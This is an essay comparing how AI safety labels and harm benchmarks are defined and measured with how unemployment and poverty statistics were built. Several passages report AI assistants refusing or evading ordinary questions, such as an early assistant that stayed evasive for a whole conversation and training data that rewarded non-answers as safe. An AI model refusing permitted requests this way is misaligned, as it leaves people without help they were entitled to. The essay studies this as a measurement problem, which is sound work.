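# Defining and measuring harm in AI safety labels: lessons from contested official statistics

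## What safety labels and official statistics have in common

A safety label is a mark or score that records whether a prompt, a response or a whole conversation with an AI model is harmful, or how harmful it is. Sometimes a person following written instructions, called a rater, assigns the label. At large scale, an AI model called a judge model usually assigns it instead. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use the labels to train their models, filter their models' outputs, compare models and decide what to release.

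Harmfulness is hard to label because nobody can observe it directly in a text. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that many responses have no objectively correct label. Graders have to infer harm from signs such as usable detail or compliance with a malicious request.

Statistical agencies have worked on a similar problem for generations. People disagree about what unemployment and poverty mean, yet governments need to publish regular figures for both that their opponents will also accept as a starting point for argument. Measurement specialists call ideas like unemployment and poverty constructs.

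### Five uses of a label

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document in which the company reports its own safety tests of the model, includes an example of a borderline response. In one test scenario, the model declined to give the injection dose requested in the prompt, but gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. Someone who works with drug users might call that sound advice. Anthropic flagged answers of this type for their procedural detail, although many of them actively discouraged drug use.

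An answer like this can enter a model's training data. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for safety evaluation and for preference selection, in which a worker picks the best of several answers. Training then pushes later models toward the version the workers favor, whether it stops at the refusal or includes the safety advice.

Filters also label each exchange while people are using the model. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned these filters conservatively so it could release an earlier model quickly in June 2026. They sometimes caught harmless requests, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sent blocked queries to a less capable model. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported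 in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A question about the dose at which a medicine becomes poisonous is close to the boundary between allowed and barred requests.

The third use is the benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, against 96.34% for the company's previous release, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of that gap to illegal substances and to answers that refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. Much of the apparent decline therefore depends on how a grader treats answers like the one about the injection. Fable 5.1 scored 0% on a companion test of over-refusal, which measures how often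 a model refuses requests it should have answered. The two results need to be read together because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first test.

Both figures then go into the system card, which outsiders read. Independent auditors use benchmark results in their recommendations, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that regulatory frameworks such as the EU's AI Act increasingly use them too. Test results also influence the company's own decision to release a model. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured a "safe completion rate" with the surrounding filters switched off, to make sure that the model's underlying behavior met the company's safety bar. The rates that decision-makers see are calculated from many individual judgments about injections, none of which decides a launch by itself.

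### Why people dispute honest figures

A national statistical agency regularly publishes statistics about a country's people, firms and prices. It sets definitions, draws a sample or runs a census, asks every respondent the same questions, scales the answers up to the whole population, releases the results on a scheduled date and revises them when better data arrive. Politicians sometimes attack an agency over an unwelcome number, but disputes also arise when everyone is acting in good faith.

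Some disputes over official statistics concern categories. *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on what large datasets leave out, gives the example of the US census, which groups Korean, Chinese, Filipino and Khmer respondents under "Asian". The international classification of diseases has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed and a commode, but only two for falls in the natural world, a cliff and "other". These categories are more useful for studying accidents in cities than in the countryside. The essay concludes from such cases that every classification system represents some group's interests. A group that the categories serve poorly can therefore object to them even if nobody has falsified the data.

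Other disputes come from plain error. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), a study of Japanese labor data, observes that governments' preliminary figures often contain non-negligible errors. It still defends these figures, arguing that a decision-maker who knows about the errors is better off with a rough early number than with none. The study had to evaluate its own early estimates against the government's final report because nobody can observe the true values.

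### From an idea to a number

People who dispute a figure may disagree about the definition of what is being counted or about how it was counted, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse. To help AI researchers separate them, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The framework divides measurement into four levels.

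The background concept is the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the explicit definition someone draws from those meanings, and it states which observable things count. The instrument is everything that produces the raw answers: the questions or prompts, the instructions, the raters or judge model, and the scoring rule. The measurement is the resulting number. Operationalization is the step from the definition to the instrument.

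| Level | "Unemployed" | "Harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Lacking work that one wants or needs | Everything people mean by a harmful answer |
| Systematized concept | Without a job, available for work and recently looking for it | Facilitates the harm requested, in one of 16 policy areas |
| Instrument | Questionnaire, interviewers, coding rules | Test prompts, grading rules, grader |
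| Measurement | The monthly unemployment rate | A harmless response rate of 94.67% |

People can dispute a statistic's definition or the instrument used to collect the data. The complaint that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work is about the definition. Someone who accepts that definition could still object to the instrument because interviewers reach too few young men. The same distinction applies to the answer about the injection. Whether advice on safer injection "facilitates" drug use is a question about the definition, and whether the grader gave any weight to the passages that discouraged use is a question about the instrument. Anthropic describes its grading here as deliberately conservative, so that staff can see a wider variety of possible failures. That is sensible for finding faults, but less obviously so for describing how harmful a model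 is.

Wallach and colleagues work through a longer example, measuring text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, list linguistic patterns such as likening a group to an animal or a disease, count each pattern in each output and add up the counts. Omitting common slurs from the list would be a fault in the definition, while a bug that drops one pattern from the total would be a fault in the instrument. Finding the bug takes technical skill, but anyone who can read the definition can notice what it leaves out. Members of the groups concerned might point out, for example, that calling disabled people "inspirational" belongs on the list. Allowing this kind of criticism is the strongest practical reason for writing down the second level, the definition.

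AI researchers often skip the step of making a broad definition precise before they collect labels. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, go almost straight from a broad definition of a stereotype to collecting judgments from online workers. The workers then have to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalization about a group is a stereotype, and they may reach contradictory answers.

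Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a safety result can change when only the scorer changes. They took five safety benchmarks, all of which draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, and collected responses to each benchmark's prompts from 13 openly available models. They then graded the same responses with all five benchmarks' scorers, so any difference on the same prompts came from the scoring. The scorer for one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, labelled 97% of the responses to its own prompts unsafe. Another benchmark's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, labelled about 12% of those responses unsafe, and the remaining three labelled between 29% and 45% unsafe. The 97% is an extreme case because that scorer labels almost any answer unsafe, whatever the prompt. Even without it, the highest rate is nearly four times the lowest.

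### Construct validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (2026) builds an index of poverty and compares it with official figures that were not used to build it. Poverty on the index was lower in regions with higher output per person, as one would expect of a real measure of poverty. The comparison leaves out census figures on education, employment and housing because the index already drew on the same conditions, so agreement would have been circular. The evidence is thin because there are only eight regions, and across 80 municipalities the index correlated only weakly with birth and death rates. Evidence for validity is usually partial, as it is here, and can grow or shrink.

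Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same case gives the same result. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate it with a survey that asks one person twice how many hours of television they watched per day last week. The true figure is 3, but the person answers 2 the first time and 4 the second. The standard model writes each answer as a true value plus an error:

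observed answer = true value + error

Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed answers that comes from differences in true values. When it is close to 1, people's answers differ almost entirely because their viewing differs, and the lower it is, the more of the difference is noise.

With labels, the true value is a property of the text rather than of the person answering, so the rater becomes part of the measuring instrument. Chew and colleagues therefore attribute error to ambiguous text, a rater's consistent bias, or temporary conditions such as tiredness. They also allow that value-laden questions, such as whether a text is hate speech, may have a different true label for each rater. This is quite possibly the case for harmfulness too, though not for the number of hours someone watches television.

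A measure can be reliable without being very valid. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology cites the legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol for drivers. The law uses this limit because anyone with a breathalyzer gets about the same reading, but some people are impaired below it and others are not impaired above it. A scorer that flags every answer is a more extreme example, because its results are perfectly consistent but don't distinguish one answer from another.

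### Where the comparison is weak

Safety labels are most like official statistics in the steps that lead from an idea to a number. The two are much less alike in what happens to the number afterwards and in what it describes.

An AI company can use its safety measurements to change a model's behavior quickly. In its June 2026 tests, Anthropic found that its new models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier ones. It largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model, and planned to address it in the training of later models. The effect of a system prompt can be large. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product in place. A statistical agency cannot change a population's behavior so directly. Its figures do influence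 people, but slowly, through the policies that follow from them. When labels are used in both training and testing, a better score may mean that the model is safer or that it has only learned to do well on the test. OpenAI guards against this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

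The company that measures an AI model's safety also sells the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits its safeguards with making the model available to all users, and a few lines later gives the price, $8 per million input tokens (the units of text for which customers pay). Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, with some outside testers whose findings contribute to launch decisions. Governments also have an interest in low unemployment figures, but they usually give their statisticians some independence from the ministry. Readers of a system card therefore have to take more on trust than readers of a labor force survey. This doesn't show that companies shade their results. Anthropic published a harmless response rate for Fable 5.1 that was the lowest of the five models in its comparison. Companies also have a commercial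 reason to avoid overly strict filters, since blocking harmless requests drives customers away.

Statistical agencies sample from a population they can describe, such as every household in the country, so they can estimate how far a result is likely to be from the true figure. Benchmark developers mostly choose their prompts deliberately. OpenAI built its main test set around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The set is therefore good for tracking progress on hard cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT gives a harmful answer.

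The obstacle is partly timing. Wallach and colleagues point out that a model has no real conversations to sample before its release. Replaying what people typed to an older model does not solve this, because each message depends on the reply before it. Simulated users are an alternative, but someone has to show that they behave like real ones.

The hardest difference to repair between safety labels and official statistics is in what they count. An unemployment rate counts unemployed people, while most safety labels judge text that may never hurt anyone. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) argues that tests of model output can indicate that harm is likely, but that whether it follows depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. The same paragraph on safer injection might reach a nurse, a person who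 was going to inject anyway, or a teenager who was undecided. In this respect a safety label is more like the blood alcohol limit than the unemployment rate, because the limit also marks a risk, and a driver can exceed it without hurting anybody.

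## Deciding what counts as harm

Before an AI company can count harmful responses, it has to decide what a harmful response is. The people who created the US unemployment rate faced a similar decision in the 1930s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which now publishes the rate, economists and statisticians had no agreed definition of unemployment before then, and rival techniques produced widely conflicting estimates during the Great Depression.

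### From willingness to activity

Many early surveys started with "gainful workers", people who had a usual occupation, which excluded young people who had never held a job. Interviewers asked gainful workers who were out of work whether they were "able" and "willing" to work, and used the answers to classify them as unemployed or not.

Researchers came to see the question as too subjective. Whether someone is willing to work depends on the job, the hours, the pay and the distance from home, and the question included none of these. A person's answer could change daily with news about local jobs. With so many people out of work, respondents may also have felt obliged to say they wanted a job.

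Under the activity concept, which replaced the earlier approach, interviewers asked what each person had done during a particular week and counted people as unemployed if they had not worked and were looking for work. The Work Projects Administration, the federal work relief agency, based a monthly national survey on this rule in 1940. The survey continues today as the Current Population Survey.

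Bancroft (1957), in *Current Unemployment Statistics of the Census Bureau and Some Alternatives*, gives a practical reason for counting job seekers. The interviewers had only moderate training and could not be expected to classify people from complicated answers, but they could record replies to a few simple questions. In Bancroft's words, "the concept was useful because it was measurable." The government also wanted to know how many people might need relief work, and a count of job seekers gave an upper limit.

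The statisticians soon made exceptions to their rule and included people who would have been looking for work but were temporarily ill, were waiting for an employer to recall them from an indefinite layoff, or believed there was no work in their occupation or community. In a town whose only industry had collapsed, looking for work would have been pointless, and it seemed wrong to exclude people for not doing it.

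Bancroft lists many others whom the count left out, including people whose employers had cut their hours, skilled workers who had taken lesser jobs after a layoff, and people who had given up and no longer showed any interest in a job. But the count included workers who had quit out of dissatisfaction and people looking for part-time jobs to earn pin money. Bancroft concluded that the figure measured the number of job applicants and was a poor guide to wasted labor or need. It was also an incomplete guide to the supply of labor. In an average month of 1951 and 1952, almost 3 million people had jobs who had not been looking for work a month earlier, and many of them had started work without searching for it.

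### Discouraged workers

The exception for people who believed there was no work was the hardest to defend. By the 1950s, the questionnaire did not ask people why they weren't looking for a job. Interviewers counted them as unemployed only if they mentioned this belief without being asked, so two people in the same position could be classified differently.

In 1961, after a magazine accused the Bureau of inflating the unemployment rate, a presidential panel called the Gordon Committee began a review. Hamel and Tucker describe opposing complaints in *Implementing the Levitan Commission's recommendations to improve labor data*. Some critics thought the rate was too high because it included people barely willing to take a job, while others thought it was too low because it excluded people who would have searched if they had thought there were jobs to find.

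In its 1962 report, the committee kept the activity concept and advised the Bureau to rely as little as possible on attitudes and volunteered remarks. From 1967, people counted as unemployed only if they were available for work and had taken specific steps to find it in the previous four weeks, unless they were on temporary layoff. The Bureau now put people who had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs in a separate group, called discouraged workers, and classed them as outside the labor force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed.

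A second panel, the Levitan Commission, criticized the definition of the new group in 1979. Hamel and Tucker report that it considered the procedure arbitrary, because students and people with family responsibilities did not qualify even if they also believed no job was available. It also considered the procedure subjective, because it relied on people saying they wanted work, whether or not they had recently looked for any. In effect, the question about willingness had returned, though only for this group. The commission proposed counting people as discouraged only if they had looked for work in the past six months. After much debate, it kept discouraged workers out of the unemployment figure.

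When the Bureau redesigned the survey in 1994, it adopted a version of this proposal with a limit of one year instead of six months. Discouraged workers now also had to say directly that they were available for a job. *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, compares the old survey with a trial of the new one that ran alongside it. In 1993 the old survey counted 1,127,000 discouraged workers and the new one counted 424,000, or 62% fewer. Most of the difference came from the new definition, especially the requirement to have searched for work, and the rest came from other changes to the questionnaire. Later research corrected some of the early estimates, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

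### One headline rate and five others

The Bureau has published alternative measures alongside the official unemployment rate since 1976. Julius Shiskin, then its commissioner, introduced them because no single measure could satisfy every analytical need or political outlook. Since 1994 there have been six, U-1 to U-6, and U-3 is the official rate. The percentages below are illustrative calculations, not official figures. They apply the six definitions to the 1993 counts that Cohany and colleagues give for the new survey.

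| Measure | Who counts | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 2.8% |
| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 3.7% |
| U-3 | All unemployed people (the official rate) | 7.3% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | 7.6% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus others who want a job, are available and have looked in the past year | 8.2% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus people who work part time because they cannot get full-time work | 12.1% |

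The table shows that discouraged workers, long a subject of argument, have a comparatively small effect on the unemployment rate. Including them raises it by 0.3 percentage points, while including people who want full-time work but have only part-time jobs raises it by almost four. Anyone who thinks the official rate is too narrow can use U-6, which comes from the same survey.

Keeping one headline rate is useful. If the Bureau published six rates of equal standing, politicians could quote whichever looked best at the time. A fixed headline rate also lets people compare this year with earlier decades. Using only that rate usually loses little information, because all six rise and fall together in recessions and recoveries. The Levitan Commission wanted readers to see the alternatives too, and at its suggestion the Bureau made the other rates more prominent in its monthly release.

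### Prompt, response, exchange or consequence

Unemployment is a condition of a person, so the statisticians knew what they were classifying. An AI company has to choose whether to label the prompt, the response, the whole exchange, or what happened to people afterwards.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and offers help with the person's own network, while another starts listing steps. The prompt has the same label in both cases, although only the second exchange is harmful.

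To measure how often this happens, they gave seven openly available models about 6,000 prompts from four public collections and collected 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Each prompt already had a label from its collection. A judge model then labeled each exchange by whether the response complied with a malicious intent, and two people checked a sample of its decisions. The prompt labels and the exchange labels agreed on only 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.06.

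About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious but only 3.66% of the pairs were harmful, so the two could not have agreed more than about 51% of the time. Nearly all the disagreement came from malicious prompts that received safe answers, and at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. The prompt labels therefore missed few harmful exchanges but flagged many harmless ones.

Some of the gap also comes from the meaning of "malicious". In one collection it refers to harmful instructions, and in two others to prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its own instructions. In those two, an injection that tricks a model into writing a harmless poem would count as malicious. The study therefore compares two definitions of harm as well as two places to look for it.

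Its results for individual models do not depend on the prompt labels. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, but only 18 drew one from all seven. On the same prompts, the share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model. A company that wants to compare models has to label exchanges, because a prompt's label is the same whichever model responds. Prompt labels are better for showing what people are trying to obtain, for example when one account repeatedly asks about weapons.

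Labellers can rarely judge whether a response is harmful without seeing the prompt. For example, "Yes, that amount would be enough" is alarming if the user asked about poison, but harmless if they asked about flour.

Consequences are the hardest of the four to observe. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Reddit posts. They used an AI model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million, and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Some of these harms would not show up in any single AI response, such as grief after a company discontinues an AI companion, or problems at work when an employer adopts AI too early.

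Reddit is useful for discovering such harms but a poor basis for estimating how common they are. Its users are younger, more often male and more often American than the general public, and some posts describe fears rather than events. The filter was also deliberately lenient, and a check of its decisions found that about three in ten of the posts it accepted were not about AI harm.

### Defining the terms or leaving them open

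A company also has to decide how much to tell its raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic experiment in which online workers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as help with a bank robbery or toxic language, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers did not define these terms but "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", because they wanted to test a training method, not settle what the words mean.

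There is a good case for this approach. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people can easily express their intuitions by making a choice but not by writing a rule. A rater who reads a whole answer about safer injection can notice that it discourages drug use, while a strict rule against procedural detail would require marking it as harmful. They also hoped that varied interpretations would produce more varied data and that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Open terms may also be harder to game. Given a list of forbidden details, a developer can train a model to omit them without changing anything else.

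However, when the researchers reviewed their crowd workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. Because the researchers left "harmful" undefined, its definition was whatever these workers had in mind, which outsiders could not inspect.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined the resulting dataset, which developers had by then used to train more than 200 models. The workers had understood "harmful" in very different ways. Some tried to provoke the model with questions about farts or alphabet soup, and others with prompts about violent crime. The dataset does not record severity, so every case has the same weight.

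Chehbouni and colleagues then read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had picked them because the alternative was worse.

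The last figure is weak evidence against open terms, because a worker who had to choose between two harmful answers would have been helped by an option to reject both, not by a definition. The 44.5% figure is more damaging to the argument about gaming. A model trained on these choices could learn that useless answers are safe, so developers can end up exploiting raters' habits even when there is no written rule to exploit.

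The problem remains when a judge model replaces the workers. Under one set of instructions, printed in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge must consider whether a response is offensive, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives consequential advice without care. It must then use its "overall judgement" to reply with a single yes or no. If the share of yes answers rose, the developer could not tell whether the model had become ruder or more dangerous.

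A written definition can still leave room for judgment. The unemployment survey counts answering a job advertisement as looking for work, but not merely reading one, and interviewers decide the less obvious cases. A company could likewise define each type of harm separately, let raters weigh the context within each type, and ask them to record which type they saw. This would keep most of the benefit of human judgment and let outsiders see what the company is counting.

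### Whose list of harms

Many companies take their categories of harm from their usage policies, the rules for how customers may use a product. This is convenient because the same categories can guide training, testing and enforcement, and the company can change them quickly when a new problem appears.

Labor statistics have the same weakness. Counting the people who receive unemployment benefits is cheap, but the result depends on who is eligible and who applies. A government that tightened the rules for benefits would reduce the count without creating any jobs. In the same way, a company that removed a category from its usage policy would reduce its harm rate without changing any response. Readers also cannot compare the harm rates of two companies whose policies differ.

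A shared taxonomy, or list of categories, avoids this. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) publishes one as part of its AILuminate benchmarks, and encourages organizations to refer to its benchmarks and risk labels when they assess suppliers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early version with 13 categories. The consortium gave priority to harms that are widely recognized as illegal or that pose especially high risks to society or individuals. The first tests covered only seven of the 13 categories.

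The later *AILuminate* (2025) sets out a written standard for deciding whether a response is "violating", and reports a grade for each type of hazard and an overall grade. The current standard, used in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), scores each response separately for "legitimization" and "enablement", and another document defines which scores amount to a violation. Each of these steps makes it easier for critics to find the exact decision they disagree with.

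Shared lists also have gaps. The 2024 version acknowledges that its taxonomy does not cover every hazard. Rowe and colleagues found that their categories from Reddit covered the established risks but also included more specific harms missing from expert lists, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. A committee that has to reach agreement will probably add such harms more slowly than a single company can. A company can avoid this delay by labelling the same responses twice, using the shared categories for comparisons between companies and its own for everyday enforcement.

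### Helpfulness needs a definition too

A model that refused every request would look harmless, so a company also needs to measure helpfulness. The usual method is to ask raters which response they prefer, but the response they prefer may not help the person who acts on it.

Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A worker can approve such a link in a second and miss the fault that a user would find by clicking on it.

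The same problem can pass into the models that learn from raters. Bai and colleagues tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which response workers would choose, on two answers to a question about US presidential elections. One was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent and detailed but gave the number of electors as 270 (it is 538) and the number of votes needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The model strongly favored the wrong answer. The researchers wrote both answers themselves, and this was the model's worst error on the test, so the example can't show how common such failures are.

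Raters comparing two responses can also favor an evasive answer because it looks safe, even if it gives the user too little information. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up by Anthropic's researchers, describes an earlier assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper traces this to workers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

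Asking whether an answer seems helpful is a little like asking whether someone is willing to work. Applying the activity concept would mean checking something observable instead, such as whether the link opens, the code runs, or the user has to ask the same question again. These checks would miss much of what people value in an answer. For example, they would not detect whether an answer comforted someone after a bereavement. A company could publish the results of these checks beside the raters' preferences, which would at least show when the two differ.

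### Four harm rates from the same responses

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose graders read 1,000 exchanges with a model. In 20, the response gives usable help with causing serious injury, and in another 30 it gives partial help. A further 50 responses are abusive but don't help with anything dangerous, and 100 only discuss a dangerous subject, such as why two cleaning products should never be mixed. The other 800 raise no concern under any definition.

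The harm rate is 2% if only usable help counts as harm, 5% if partial help also counts, 10% if abuse counts too, and 20% if any engagement with a dangerous subject is enough. All four rates are accurate, and a press release could call any of them "the share of harmful responses".

A company could instead publish all four, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does with U-1 to U-6. The table adds a second invented model, Model B, to show what readers would gain. Of its 1,000 responses, 30 give usable help, 30 give partial help, 10 are only abusive and 100 merely engage with a dangerous subject.

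| Measure | What counts as harmful | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | Usable help with serious injury | 2% | 3% |
| H-2 | H-1 plus partial help | 5% | 6% |
| H-3 | H-2 plus abuse | 10% | 7% |
| H-4 | H-3 plus any engagement with a dangerous subject | 20% | 17% |

Model B is safer by H-3 and H-4 but more dangerous by H-1 and H-2. A company that published only H-4 could truthfully announce that harm had fallen by 15%, even though usable help with serious injury had risen by half. The official unemployment measures seldom conflict like this, because a recession pushes all of them up. Harm rates can easily move in opposite directions, since training a model to be polite does not necessarily make it more careful about injuries. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason than the Bureau to publish several rates.

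Each rate would need a note on what the graders labelled and which exchanges they included. The choice of denominator, the total number of cases counted, can change a rate as much as the definition of harm can. Hamel and Tucker estimate that leaving full-time students out of the labor force would have lowered the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. In the invented example, if only 400 of the 1,000 prompts involved anything dangerous and all 20 cases of usable help came from those, Model A's H-1 would be 5% of the risky exchanges instead of 2% of all exchanges.

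The company would also have to name its headline rate before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could pick whichever rate had improved. Ease of measurement is a poor guide to choosing a definition. H-4 is probably the easiest to apply consistently, since a rater only has to recognize the subject, but it counts a safety warning about cleaning products as harm. H-1 is much closer to what people fear, but raters may need expert knowledge to tell whether the help would work. The statisticians of the 1930s had an easier choice, because looking for work was simple to observe and close to what the government wanted to know.

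## Setting the threshold between harmful and acceptable

Harm comes in degrees, so a company that has defined it still has to decide how much is enough to count. A response that names one ingredient of a poison is less dangerous than a full recipe, and many possible responses fall between the two. Economists have the same difficulty with poverty. Incomes range from almost nothing to billions of dollars with no natural gap, so somebody has to decide where to put the poverty line.

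### A line built from food budgets

In the early 1960s Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, was studying which kinds of families with children were most at risk of poverty. The government had no official figure for what a family needed to live on, but it had standards for food in the Department of Agriculture's plans for feeding a family at different levels of cost.

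Orshansky used the economy plan, which was the cheapest of four, as Fisher (2008) recounts in *Remembering Mollie Orshansky*. According to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, the Department of Agriculture described this plan as "designed for temporary or emergency use when funds are low." To get from food to a family's total needs, she turned to a 1955 survey in which families of three or more people spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. She therefore multiplied by three:

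poverty line = cost of the economy food plan × 3

For a nonfarm couple with two children, this gave $3,165 a year, which allowed about 72 cents per person per day for food. Orshansky also calculated a second line from the somewhat more generous low-cost plan. The American Prospect (1994) puts it at $3,995 for the same family, or 26% higher. A family with $3,500 was poor only by the higher line, and no fact about nutrition or spending could settle which line was right. The multiplier mattered just as much. If families had spent a quarter of their income on food instead of a third, the same method would have given $4,220 instead of $3,165.

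The federal government adopted a version of the lower line in 1969, and ASPE notes that people made relatively little use of the higher one. Orshansky's choices were partly arbitrary, but she gave a reason for each, and a critic could change a choice and recalculate the line.

### Absolute and relative lines

The US poverty line is absolute. The government raises it as prices rise, so it represents roughly the same purchasing power from decade to decade, however rich the country becomes.

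A relative poverty line moves with other people's incomes. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, sets its line at 60% of median income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size. If the median is €20,000, the line is €12,000, and someone with €11,000 is below it. If every income then doubles, that person has €22,000 and can buy twice as much, but the line has risen to €24,000, so they still count as poor. In a slump that hits middle incomes hardest, the relative poverty rate can fall without anyone becoming better off.

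An absolute poverty line is better for measuring whether people can afford the basics, and a relative line is better for measuring whether they can live as most of their neighbors do. A line's usefulness also depends on where it is applied. *A relative view of global poverty* (Tetteh-Baah, 2024) shows that in 2017, 12.3% of Americans were below the US line but only 1.25% were below the World Bank's global line. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) applies Britain's threshold, close to $30 a day, to everyone on Earth and finds that 80% of people are poor.

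### The World Bank's revision of June 2025

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty combines the two approaches. It is absolute in use, because it represents the same purchasing power in every country. But the Bank sets it at the median of the national poverty lines in low-income countries, so it reflects what those countries' governments regard as poverty. The first version, from 1990, was about $1 a day and was based on six countries' lines.

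In June 2025 the Bank repeated the calculation with 23 countries. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00 to replace the previous international line of $2.15. With the new line and new data, the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0% of the world's population to 10.5%.

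Nobody had become poorer as a result. The Bank had changed three things at once: prices, national poverty lines and household surveys.

To compare countries, the Bank converts local currencies into "international dollars", which adjust for differences in the cost of living. Updating the conversion rates from 2017 to 2021 would alone have raised the line by about 35 cents, from $2.15 to about $2.50. Much of that increase was ordinary inflation, since US prices rose by 11% over those four years.

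The other 50 cents came largely from higher national lines. Several low-income countries, mostly in West Africa, had started to record household consumption more thoroughly, for example by asking about food eaten away from home. Governments there base their poverty lines partly on what households consume, so more complete records led to higher lines. Burkina Faso's rose from $2.16 to $3.04 and Mali's from $1.95 to $3.41, although some of each increase reflects the new prices. The World Bank therefore describes the new international line as a better measurement of basic needs, not a more ambitious standard for escaping poverty.

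The third change was to the surveys that measure what people consume. India's new survey asked people to recall their spending over different periods, and it recorded more spending. Data for India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India* reports that changing the recall periods alone cut India's estimated poverty rate for 2011–12 from 23% to 16%.

Our World in Data separates the effect of the line from the effect of the data, using estimates for 2024:

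| Data and line | People in extreme poverty, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Old data, old line of $2.15 | 692 million |
| New data, line raised only for US inflation ($2.38) | 540 million |
| New data, new line of $3.00 | 817 million |

The new survey and price data together removed about 150 million people from the count, and raising the line by more than inflation added about 277 million. The price data showed that living costs in poor countries were lower than previously thought.

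India's share is harder to isolate. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau states in *India's Poverty Story Transformed* (2025) that the new line would have added 226 million people to the global count. The actual increase was 125 million, so India's revised data would account for a reduction of about 101 million. This estimate is rough, since the same press release puts the reduction at 125 million. The World Bank's (2025) regional figures are also consistent with a reduction. Its new estimates for 2022 show 45 million fewer extremely poor people in South Asia than the old ones, and 111 million more in Sub-Saharan Africa.

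Better surveys thus both lowered and raised the number of people counted as poor. In India, they raised recorded consumption, which moved many people above the poverty line. In West Africa, they also raised the line used worldwide. India's own poverty line does not enter the median because India is not a low-income country.

The Bank had good reason to apply the same rule as before, since a rule it could suspend whenever the result was awkward would be worth little. The rule's weakness is that a few governments can strongly influence the line. Our World in Data points out that many low-income countries' lines now cluster near $2.00 or near $3.40, and the median falls between the two clusters. The working paper behind the revision, *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025), tested other ways of combining the national lines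 and got similar values. This supports the choice of the median, but the line would still move if several of these countries changed their surveys again.

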